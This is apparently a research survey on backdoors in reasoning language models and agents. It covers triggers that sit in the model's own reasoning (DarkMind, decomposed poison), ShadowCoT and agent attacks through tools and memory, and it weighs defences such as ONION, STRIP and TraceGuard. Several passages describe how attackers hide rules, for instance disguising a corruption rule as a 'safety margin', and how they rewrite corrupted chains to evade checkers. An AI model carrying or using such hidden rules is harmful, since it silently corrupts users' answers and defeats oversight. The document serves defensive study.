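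*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in coding agents that reason. It is planted through an adapter, and its trigger appears in the result of a tool call. The researchers suspected that poisoned examples alone could teach the model to release the payload after any tool result, with or without the trigger, so they added examples with the same results minus the trigger, in which the agent continues its task. Training a latent trigger would probably run into the same problem, and it might be worse, because the steps of a solution resemble each other more than a tool result resembles a query.

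A trigger can also move between stages of an agent's work after it enters. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) sorts attacks on agents by whether the trigger enters at the planning, memory or tool-use stage. On an agent built around a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 78% of attacks through memory, 60% through tools and 44% through planning. If an agent copies a trigger from its memory into its plan, the agent itself has written the words that set off the next step. This blurs the boundary with latent triggers, but the words can still be traced back to an external text.

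### A trigger that the model writes itself

There appears to be no published experiment that clearly trains a model to misbehave when a particular word, value or decision comes up in its own reasoning, with an innocent query and no instruction to do so. New preprints on backdoors come out often, so one may exist.

*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* resembles a backdoor triggered by the model's own reasoning, but its triggers come from outside the model. It fine-tunes a model to respond to four invisible tokens. The first leaves the reasoning and answer correct, the second weakens the reasoning, the third makes the reasoning wrong but keeps the answer right, and the fourth makes both wrong. A separate program counts how many different trigger words the user has sent and inserts the matching token, which never appears in the user's visible request. The attacker therefore has to control the software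 around the model, and activation still depends on the user's queries. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions even more unusual trained triggers, such as the act of fine-tuning the model or several short strings scattered through a conversation.

Yang and colleagues mention older attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an attacker picks a particular action as the trigger. These attacks are similar to triggers in a language model's reasoning, but the agents do not reason in words, and the summary does not make clear whether the action is the backdoored agent's own or an opponent's.

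The nearest case with measurements is the decomposed poison in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*. It uses four similar problems about the last three digits of a product, one each for factorials, Fibonacci numbers, Lucas numbers and Mersenne numbers. In each poisoned example, the reasoning began on one problem, falsely claimed that it was equivalent to the next, and solved the next one. The question and the answer stayed clean. Some examples taught the switch from factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others from Fibonacci to Lucas, and others from Lucas to Mersenne.

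When a user asks about factorials, the first switch has a query trigger because the user's problem sets it off. A second switch, from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, would have a latent trigger because the user never mentioned Fibonacci numbers and the model introduced them in its own reasoning.

The researchers tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 new questions of each type. Their results let readers compare how often the model left the Fibonacci problem when the user had asked about it and when the model had brought it up itself.

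| Poisoned examples per switch | Asked about Fibonacci: moved on | Asked about factorials: switched to Fibonacci | Of those, moved on again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 12 |
| 40 | 52 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 |
| 50 | 73 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 2 |
| 60 | 77 of 100 | 68 of 100 | 6 |
| 70 | 79 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 3 |

With 30 examples per switch, the model moved on about a third of the time, whether the query or its own reasoning triggered the switch. With more training, the query-triggered switch became routine and the self-triggered one nearly vanished. At 70 examples, 79% of the chains that began on Fibonacci numbers moved on, compared with 3 of the 83 that reached them on their own.

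The results may reflect the training data rather than any difficulty in training latent triggers. Every example that switched from factorials to Fibonacci numbers then solved the Fibonacci problem to the end, so the examples also trained the model to stay on a problem after switching to it. Adding more poisoned data reinforced that behavior too. The 30-example row is weak evidence because it is based on a dozen chains, but it suggests that a condition in the model's own text can work about as well as one in the query when the examples don't also train the opposite behavior.

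The weak effect on answers similarly came partly from the clean answers in the model's training data. At 70 examples, the corrupted reasoning reached the answer only 14% of the time. When the researchers also corrupted the training answers for the last switch, 84% of the model's answers for that switch were poisoned, while the rate for the other two stayed at 14% on average. An attacker would not have to include clean answers.

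The poisoned examples also contained a meaningless marker where the new problem began, and the trained model wrote the marker itself whenever it switched problems. Without the marker, the share of corrupted chains fell from 63.75% to 50%. The marker therefore increased the share by about a quarter. The paper reports an increase of up to 127.5%, which is actually 63.75 as a percentage of 50. Placing the marker at the start of the answer as well raised the share of poisoned answers from 14% to 19.25%. The marker evidently helps the model change direction, but it is less clear that it acts as a trigger, because the model writes it after announcing the switch.

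### How the survey classifies these attacks

Hu and colleagues' survey (Findings of ACL 2026, July) divides reasoning backdoors into three classes. In an associative attack, the trigger makes the model skip its reasoning and go straight to the malicious output. In a passive attack, the model follows a planted rule. In an active attack, it learns a faulty pattern from corrupted examples and applies it to new problems. The table lists these classes alongside the two locations that matter to a defender.

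| Attack | Where the trigger sits | Where the harm appears | Class in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Query | Reasoning and answer | Active |
| Breaking of Thought | Query | Missing reasoning | Associative |
| BadThink | Query | Length of reasoning | Not covered |
| Two-stage hijacking | Query | Reasoning and answer | Not covered |
| Query-Attack | Query | Actions and purchase | Passive |
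| Observation-Attack | Search results | Purchase | Passive |
| Thought-Attack | Query | Choice of tool | Passive |
| Decomposed poison | Query, then reasoning | Mostly reasoning | Passive |
| DarkMind | Reasoning | Reasoning or answer | Passive |

Hu and colleagues distinguish where the harm appears only within the associative class, where they separate attacks that dictate the output from attacks that disrupt the reasoning, such as Breaking of Thought. They divide the passive class by whether an attack changes the model's overall aim or its individual steps. They group a different overthinking attack with those that change the overall aim, and BadThink would presumably belong there too. The two-stage attack would be hard to classify. After its first stage, the trigger leads to a harmful answer whatever the reasoning contains, which seems associative. After its second, the reasoning follows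 a planted pattern, which seems passive.

The passive class alone includes all three trigger locations in the table. The survey describes the agent attacks as planting triggers in intermediate steps, which fits the Observation-Attack but not the other two forms.

The survey covers trigger location in its discussion of open problems, where Hu and colleagues treat planting a backdoor and activating it as separate questions. They note that most attacks rely on explicit triggers in the input, which filters and human readers can detect, and that any external trigger makes an attack less stealthy. They expect future attacks to move towards triggers based on broad conditions of meaning, with no special token. DarkMind, which they cite, already worked without an external trigger. They describe DarkMind as working through in-context examples, which it does not need, so readers could easily mistake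 it for a variant of BadChain.

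## Why scanning the user's query misses the trigger, and what else can be checked

Most defences against backdoors in language models assume that the attacker has inserted something into the user's text, and each looks for a side effect of that insertion. An attack with a latent trigger inserts nothing there, so it produces no such side effects.

### What each kind of scan relies on

ONION, a widely used input scan, looks for words that don't fit. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$,

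$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right)$$

ONION, as described in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025), computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole query, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of the remaining words. Each word gets the suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. If someone inserts a nonsense string into "the soup was cold", the sentence might have a perplexity of 900 with the string and 80 without it. The string would then score 820 and stand out from the other words. The scoring model can be small and need little compute. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

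Other detectors alter the query and measure how the output changes. STRIP changes several copies of the input in different ways and measures how much the predictions vary, according to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022). A trigger tends to force the same answer even when the words around it change, so too little variation is suspicious. RAP adds a specially built word that lowers the model's confidence on clean text but has little effect when a trigger is present. MDP hides random words and measures how sensitive the output is to the change. All three methods work only if the trigger is in the query and outweighs everything else there.

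A defender can also rewrite the query without looking for the trigger. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) describes two such defences against triggers that consist of a sentence structure. One translates the text into another language and back, and the other changes its syntax. Both removed a considerable number of the triggers. Xiang and colleagues tried similar defences on BadChain, but shuffled the worked examples in the prompt instead of rewriting the query. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so rewriting works only if the trigger lies in the wording or the order.

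Finally, a defender can train a model to recognise suspicious prompts, as Truong and Le do in Critical-CoT. They insert odd symbols, rare phrases and ordinary-sounding phrases at random places in training questions, and have a clean model write responses that point out the insertion and then solve the problem normally. The protected model learns from these responses, mixed with clean examples so that it doesn't flag everything. In a further round of training, it learns to prefer the careful response over a corrupted one, and a plain answer over a false alarm. This covers more kinds of trigger than ONION does, but the model still learns to look for something out of place in a question or in worked examples.

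These methods find nothing unusual when a user asks DarkMind's assistant about the baker's 12 and 20 loaves. Every word fits the question, so ONION's scores are ordinary. If STRIP changes the numbers, the answers change too, as they would with a clean model, because the payload adds 1 to whatever number it finds. A paraphrased question still requires adding the two batches. With a common-word trigger, a paraphrase might change whether the word appears in the reasoning, but it is as likely to introduce the word as to remove it.

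Guo and colleagues similarly argue that shuffling worked examples would not stop DarkMind, because the attack does not need them. They report no experiment on this, but the reasoning is sound for the attack as they normally run it.

### Why the queries carry no information

Better software can't solve this problem. Suppose a scanner has to decide whether an assistant is clean or backdoored, and it sees only the queries that users send. Let $D(q)$ be the probability that a user sends query $q$, and let $S(q)$ be the probability that the scanner raises an alarm on it. For a clean assistant, the chance of an alarm on a given query is

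$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean}) = \sum_q D(q)\,S(q)$$

A latent trigger leaves the query exactly as the user wrote it, and users don't know which kind of assistant they have. The queries sent to a backdoored assistant therefore follow the same distribution $D$, and the chance of an alarm is the same sum:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}) = \sum_q D(q)\,S(q)$$

So the scanner's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, whatever $S$ is. If half of all assistants were backdoored, the scanner would judge half of them correctly, even if it flagged all of them or none. More data doesn't help, because queries drawn from $D$ have the same distribution whether or not the assistant is backdoored.

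Unlike DarkMind's attacker, BadChain's attacker changes the queries. Suppose a rare phrase appears in one in 100 queries to an attacked system and never appears otherwise. A scanner that recognised the phrase would detect it at least once in 500 queries with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. The difficulty with BadChain is recognising the phrase, whereas even a scanner that recognised every phrase in the language would do no better than chance against DarkMind.

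The argument assumes that users behave the same way with both assistants. This is true of their opening questions but not necessarily of what they write next. Someone who gets 99 dollars for the baker's bread may reply that this looks wrong. A backdoored assistant would probably get more such complaints than a clean one, so a platform that tracked them might notice a problem. But the complaints would be reactions to the assistant's answers, and a clean assistant built on a weak model would get them too.

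The sample questions that the assistant displays are another possible exception. A DarkMind attacker chooses samples that rarely lead to the trigger, so users who click on them will send fewer queries that do. However, a clean assistant with the same samples would receive the same queries, and anyone can read the samples without scanning traffic.

### What a scanner could do if it knew the rule

A scanner that knew the hidden rule would have the easier task of predicting which queries will set off the backdoor. The argument about distributions doesn't rule this out, and for some triggers it would be simple. GenVerifyCode, the assistant that writes verification codes, responds to words about security, and the model will nearly always write such words when asked for a login code.

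Arithmetic is harder. Suppose a shop has 40 pencils and sells 15 and then 5 more. One solution subtracts twice, giving 25 and then 20, and contains no addition. Another adds the sales first and then subtracts 20 from 40. With a rule that adds 1 to the first number in every addition, the second solution gives 21 pencils sold and 19 left. All that a scanner could predict is a probability,

$$\pi(q) = P(\text{some step } r_i \text{ meets the condition} \mid q)$$

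To estimate how likely a query is to produce the trigger in the model's reasoning, the scanner would in effect have to run the model on the query several times and count the chains that contain the trigger. If the true probability is one half, an estimate from ten chains would typically be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction. Even with a perfect estimate, the scanner would be wrong half the time on such a query, because the user receives a newly sampled chain.

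Attackers face the same limit. Guo and colleagues found that a few of the sample questions they had selected as harmless still led to an addition.

A scanner for the addition rule would also flag a large share of ordinary school-level word problems. When Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o solve 125 GSM8K questions, its reasoning contained 102 steps with an addition, 32 of them at the third step. Each question has only one third step, so the scanner would have flagged at least 32 questions (26%) and at most 102 (82%).

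A defender who knows the rule doesn't need a scanner, because the rule is in the assistant's instructions and the platform can delete it. Without knowing the rule, a defender would have to check for every operation, letter and common word an attacker might have chosen, and almost any query leads to at least one of them.

Sorting queries by topic doesn't detect a backdoor, but it can help a platform direct resource-intensive checks to the answers where a successful backdoor would do the most harm. For example, the platform could check answers about passwords, medicines or money more strictly, whether or not it suspects the assistant.

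### ShadowCoT's trigger is visible but ordinary

ShadowCoT escapes the same scans, but instead because its trigger is hard to distinguish from something a user might write. Its gate tests the user's query, so triggered queries follow a different distribution from normal ones, and a good enough scanner could tell them apart.

Zhao and colleagues wanted a trigger phrase that blends into the prompt and passes filters for rare tokens. They first considered a generic request to reason step by step, but users write that so often that it would have set off the backdoor by accident, so they settled on variants specific to each kind of problem. ONION, which looks for words whose removal lowers perplexity, would probably miss such a phrase. Words in a fluent sentence make their neighbours more predictable, so deleting one usually raises perplexity.

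The more ordinary a trigger phrase is, the harder it is to detect, but the more often it activates the backdoor by accident. A DarkMind attacker doesn't face this trade-off in the query, because the attack depends on ordinary users setting off the backdoor without knowing it.

A defender could find ShadowCoT's trigger by counting repeated sentences if the same closing remark appears word for word in hundreds of otherwise unrelated queries. A separate model could also reduce each query to the bare problem before the attacked model reads it. This would probably remove a remark about careful reasoning, which contributes nothing to a question about apples. Paraphrasing is less promising because the gate compares meanings, so a faithful paraphrase might still pass it. These methods are untested against ShadowCoT, and though each could work against it in principle, they could not work on DarkMind.

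Critical-CoT might also catch triggers of this kind, since its training includes ordinary-sounding phrases. Truong and Le accept that the model will sometimes mistake a harmless phrase for a trigger, but argue that this does no harm because the phrase has no bearing on the right answer. That is reasonable for a typing error in a mathematics problem, but less convincing for a request to round to the nearest dollar, which changes the answer even though it looks incidental.

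### Reading the instructions

The instructions of a customized assistant are the only place where a DarkMind backdoor is always present. They contain the backdoor rule before any user sends a query, and whether or not a query triggers it, so one careful reading could find it. The argument about distributions does not apply to the instructions, because a backdoored assistant's instructions differ from a clean one's.

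Some of DarkMind's refinements make its instructions easier to recognise. One version tells the model to work out an honest solution privately and then keep the altered solution as close to it as possible. GPT-3.5 often couldn't follow this procedure. On o1, the average similarity between the clean and altered responses reached 99.6%, and responses took only 5% to 8% longer, so a user comparing two replies would see almost no difference. But an honest mathematics tutor has no reason to prepare a second version of each solution, so a reviewer who found this procedure in the instructions should need little further evidence of a backdoor.

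The 99.6% is also weaker evidence about detection than it seems, because Guo and colleagues measured it by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly capture what a text is about. A solution that adds 12 and 20 to get 33 has almost the same embedding as one that gets 32, since both are about the same things, but anyone who checks the addition will notice the error at once.

An attacker can also disguise the rule as a rounding convention or a "safety margin" with the same effect, which a reviewer searching for a redefined plus sign might miss. Legitimate assistants also use such conventions, and only someone who knows the assistant's purpose can tell whether this one belongs. This is a reason to check the assistant's behavior as well as its instructions.

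### Checking every step again

A corrupted chain contains at least one step that doesn't follow from the question or the steps before it, and checking for such a step requires no knowledge of the trigger. The simplest tool, a calculator, would catch "12 + 20 = 33" but miss "13 + 20 = 33" when the 13 appears nowhere in the question. That sum is correct, and the error lies in the 13. A checker therefore has to verify both that each step is correct and that its starting points have support.

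The group that built DarkMind has since built a checker of this kind. In *TraceGuard*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a small separate model to read the question, the whole chain of thought and the answer. The model labels each step as supported or unsupported, then gives a verdict on the chain. They call the first unsupported step the point of fracture, which distinguishes the step that introduced an error from later steps that only inherited it. Because the model also reads the answer, it could in principle catch attacks such as *MirageBackdoor*, which leaves the visible reasoning correct and makes only the answer wrong.

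Guo and colleagues first trained the checker on 4,000 labelled chains, some clean and some corrupted, but this wasn't enough. In one example, the correct solution subtracted 125 from 813, but the altered chain added the two numbers. The checker accepted the change, apparently because the surrounding text read smoothly, and then approved the later arithmetic that depended on it. The researchers then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the checker for labelling the right steps as well as for reaching the right verdict.

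They tested it on 4,100 new examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the family of attacks they call latent, averaged over arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The last column is the strictest because a verdict counts only if the label on every step is also correct. Chain-of-Scrutiny is an earlier method, adapted by the researchers to the same task, that prompts a model to look for contradictions in a chain of reasoning.

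| Checker | Labels on steps | First bad step | Verdict with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no training | 52.7 | 55.9 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, Chain-of-Scrutiny | 84.4 | 75.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, TraceGuard | 95.9 | 95.2 | 91.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, no training | 78.4 | 71.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Chain-of-Scrutiny | 85.1 | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, TraceGuard | 97.2 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, with instructions | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

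Guo and colleagues emphasise that a trained 4-billion-parameter model beats an untrained one five times its size. The trained model scores 91.0 on the strict measure, against 32.2 for the larger one. On the labels alone the scores are 95.9 and 78.4, so much of the larger model's failure comes from getting one label wrong somewhere in a chain. The last row is at least as interesting, because GPT-5.6-Terra, a current commercial model, scores almost perfectly with only instructions. It also wrote some of the chains used in the study, so its score may overstate its ability.

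#### What the TraceGuard scores leave out

None of this tests DarkMind directly. The latent family includes attacks triggered by the user's input or by retrieved documents, as well as hidden rules, and the researchers generated the corrupted chains for the study instead of collecting them from assistants with planted instructions. The trigger's location shouldn't matter much to a checker that looks only for unsupported steps. However, the checker's score evidently depends on the style of the chain. In a smaller experiment, a checker trained on chains from GPT-5.6-Terra scored 82.5 on the strict measure for new chains from the same model, and 72.4 for chains from Qwen-Plus, which were not in its training data. Training on a mixture of two models' chains raised the Qwen-Plus score to 76.4.

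The subject of the questions matters even more. The Qwen checker, trained only on commonsense questions, still scored 89.5 on arithmetic but fell to 48.5 on symbolic problems such as joining letters. An attacker who knew which subjects the checker had covered could target one it had not.

False alarms are the other practical problem. After the final training, the three smaller checkers flagged between 7.0% and 14.1% of clean chains. Suppose one chain in 100 is corrupted, and a checker catches 95% of the corrupted chains and wrongly flags 7% of the clean ones. Out of every 10,000 chains, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 693, so only 12% of its alarms would be genuine. A user who saw a warning on one in 14 correct solutions would soon stop reading the warnings.

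The same checker is far more useful for judging an assistant than for judging a single answer. If the trigger comes up in a quarter of an assistant's chains, the checker would flag about 29% of them, compared with 7% for a clean assistant. Over 100 conversations, that is roughly 29 alarms against 7, a difference that no scan of the queries could produce. A platform that knows the normal alarm rate for that kind of question could hardly miss it.

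The small checkers should be fast enough for this. On a single graphics card, they began to respond within 28 to 43 milliseconds and used about 24 to 25 gigabytes of memory. GPT-5.6-Terra, accessed over the internet, took 622 milliseconds to begin responding.

#### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can try to write corrupted steps that a checker will accept. Guo and colleagues simulated this with a second model that rewrote corrupted chains up to 20 times. After each attempt, it received only the checker's verdict on whether the chain was clean. The rewritten chain had to keep the same flaw and lead to the same wrong answer. On chains that the checkers had initially caught, the Qwen version of TraceGuard rejected every rewrite in 73.3% of cases, and the Llama 3.2 3B version did so in 62.1%. Without TraceGuard training, the same models did so in 20.0% and 12.0% of cases.

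This is a harder test than DarkMind would be, because a DarkMind attacker writes the rule once and doesn't edit individual answers. But an attacker with a copy of the checker could try many versions of the rule before publishing the assistant, and the experiment doesn't cover that.

#### The checker has to be separate

In its original form, Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model inspect its own reasoning. This can work when the answer contradicts the steps. For example, one of DarkMind's payloads shifts a multiple-choice answer to the next letter, so the model could notice on a second look that its reasoning supports B but its answer is C. Truong and Le point out that the method fails when the corrupted steps and the answer agree, as they do when one altered addition carries through the rest of the chain.

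The hidden rule also stays active when the same assistant runs the check. TraceGuard avoids this by using a separate model that never reads the assistant's instructions.

Agents need a slightly different check because the harm may be in their actions. Hu and colleagues describe ReAgent, a defence that compares an agent's thoughts with its actions and also tries to reconstruct the user's request from the agent's record of its thoughts. For the shopping agent that buys only Adidas, the reconstructed request might be for Adidas sneakers when the user asked only for sneakers. ReAgent works through prompts alone, without access to the model's weights.

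#### ShadowCoT's detection rates

Zhao and colleagues, who designed ShadowCoT, ran three checks on 800 triggered inputs per attack: Chain-of-Scrutiny, a test of whether the output stays stable when the prompt changes, and a filter for output with unusually high perplexity. On average, the checks flagged 42.3% of BadChain's outputs, 32.2% of DarkMind's and 11.7% of ShadowCoT's. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the rival attacks themselves, and their DarkMind may not have had a latent trigger at all. The figures are also hard to interpret because they report no false-alarm rate. If the checks also flag 12% of clean outputs, they can't tell ShadowCoT's outputs from clean ones. If they flag no clean outputs, even an 11.7% rate would expose an assistant after a few dozen triggered answers. Chain-of-Scrutiny's 11.3% may also depend on which model did the checking. Zhao and colleagues describe the check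 as the model verifying its own chain, presumably with the trigger still in the prompt and the backdoor still active, and small models did badly at this task in the TraceGuard tests even without a backdoor.

### Asking the same model without the instructions

A more direct way to check a customized assistant is to ask the underlying model the same question without the custom instructions. If the plain model's answer is that the baker took 96 dollars and the assistant's is 99, either the instructions caused the difference or one of the answers is an ordinary mistake.

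DarkMind's published results allow a rough estimate of how well comparing the assistant's answers with the plain model's would work. Without a backdoor, GPT-4o solved 93.9% of GSM8K questions. With a backdoor rule that alters a number in each addition, it gave a wrong answer to 90.5% of triggered questions and solved 92.5% of the others. If the two versions make mistakes independently, the plain model would be right and the assistant wrong on about 85% of triggered questions, and they would disagree on at most about 13% of untriggered ones. The gap is wide, but the accuracies come from the whole benchmark, and triggered questions may be easier or harder than average.

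A user can check an assistant's answer by pasting the question into another assistant and comparing the two answers. The first assistant's hidden rule can't affect the second answer, whereas it could affect every answer in a vote among several from the first assistant. The comparison needs no special access and works even if the first assistant hides its reasoning, but it requires a second answer per question.

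The method suits tasks with one right answer. Two sound summaries of a news story will differ, as will two sound programs, so disagreement there proves little. Legitimate instructions can also cause disagreement. A tax assistant that applies its country's rules should give different answers from a general model that doesn't know which country is meant.

A platform could narrow this down, because it holds the instructions. It could delete one sentence at a time, ask the assistant a fixed set of questions after each deletion, and see which deletion changes the answers. ONION does the same with the query, but measures perplexity instead of the correctness of answers. A sentence that makes arithmetic worse doesn't belong in a mathematics tutor's instructions, even if it looks harmless. The test works only if the questions trigger the rule, but a few dozen varied word problems would almost certainly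 include additions. A rule about one rare word might go unnoticed, though it would also harm fewer people. Guo and colleagues report no test of either comparison as a defence.

### Statistics of the replies

Guo and colleagues looked for traces of DarkMind in the model's replies. They collected 100 replies from GPT-4o on the CSQA benchmark with the backdoor and 100 without, and compared how often each token appeared. Token frequencies differed noticeably between the two sets because the backdoored assistant wrote out its check for the trigger, which added text about its intermediate reasoning.

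They then changed the instructions so that the check no longer appeared in the reply. The token distribution became close to that of a clean assistant, while the attack's trigger success rate fell only from 85.6% to 82.8% and its attack success rate from 67.2% to 64.5%.

They conclude that statistical analysis of tokens and of reasoning steps isn't reliable enough to detect the attack. The experiment supports this conclusion for tokens. The difference they found came from clumsy wording and had little to do with wrong answers, so it is unsurprising that better wording removed it. They describe no corresponding test on the content of the steps, and their later results with TraceGuard suggest that checking the content works much better than counting words.

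Even the original difference would have been hard to use, because it appeared between two collections of replies, one of which came from a clean copy of the assistant. Someone outside the platform who suspects an assistant doesn't have a clean copy, and someone inside would have to find the suspicious instructions and remove them to make one.

Hu and colleagues list a related defence that uses the number of reasoning steps as a warning sign. It might expose a backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning or pad it out, but it would miss a backdoor rule that adds 1 to a number, because that doesn't change the step count.

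### Searching the weights for a trigger

A different family of scanners inspects the model itself and tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which researchers developed for image classifiers, is the standard example. For each output $y^*$ that an attacker might want, it searches for the smallest addition $\delta$ that pushes ordinary inputs towards it:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \oplus \delta),\; y^*\big) + \lambda \lvert \delta \rvert$$

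Here $M$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its output is from $y^*$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large additions. If a tiny change is enough to produce one particular output, the model probably has a backdoor for that output. The search requires access to the model's parameters, as Guo and colleagues note, so outsiders who can use a commercial model only through its interface cannot run it.

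Such a search would not detect DarkMind even with full access, because the model's parameters are clean. Fine-tuning on clean data, a common way to remove a backdoor, would also fail. Truong and Le explain that it doesn't help against BadChain because the model was never altered, which is also true of DarkMind.

If an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger in its own reasoning, scanning the user's query can miss it. The scan varies the input $x$, but the backdoor depends on the steps the model writes afterwards. Searching for queries that lead the model to write the trigger would be indirect and unreliable. A scanner could instead insert candidate steps into a partly written solution and check how the model continues, since a model processes its own earlier text as it processes any other text.

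The target $y^*$ is the harder obstacle. Neural Cleanse can try every label of an image classifier as the target, but a rule that adds 1 has no fixed output, because the wrong answer is 99 for one question and 19 for another. The scanner would have to search for "any wrong answer", and a language model gives plenty of those without a backdoor. ShadowCoT, as published, poses a different difficulty because part of the backdoor is the program that decides when to swap the attention heads. A defender who received the complete package could read that program and find the trigger phrase.

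### When nobody outside can see the reasoning

Checking each reasoning step requires access to the full chain of thought, but companies that sell reasoning models often show users only a summary, which may leave out the addition that went wrong. In one DarkMind example, o1's summary includes the step where it reversed its result, but it could just as well have described the same reasoning as "weighing the evidence about the fish's eyes" and left out the reversal.

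The condition for a latent trigger may be met in a part of the reasoning that the user never sees, so searching the visible text for the trigger can fail even if the searcher knows what to look for. If the user asks the assistant to show its work, the model writes that explanation after it has produced the result, so the explanation can be tidy and consistent regardless of how it reached that result.

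TraceGuard has the same dependence. Guo and colleagues present it as a local barrier between an organisation's software and an untrusted model, so that sensitive reasoning doesn't go to another company. They count models behind commercial interfaces as untrusted. If such a model returns only a summary of its reasoning, the organisation can check only the summary. The company that runs the model has the full chain and, for a customized assistant, the instructions too. An ordinary user of the baker's assistant sees only the question and the answer, but can check the answer by adding 12 and 20 or asking someone else to.
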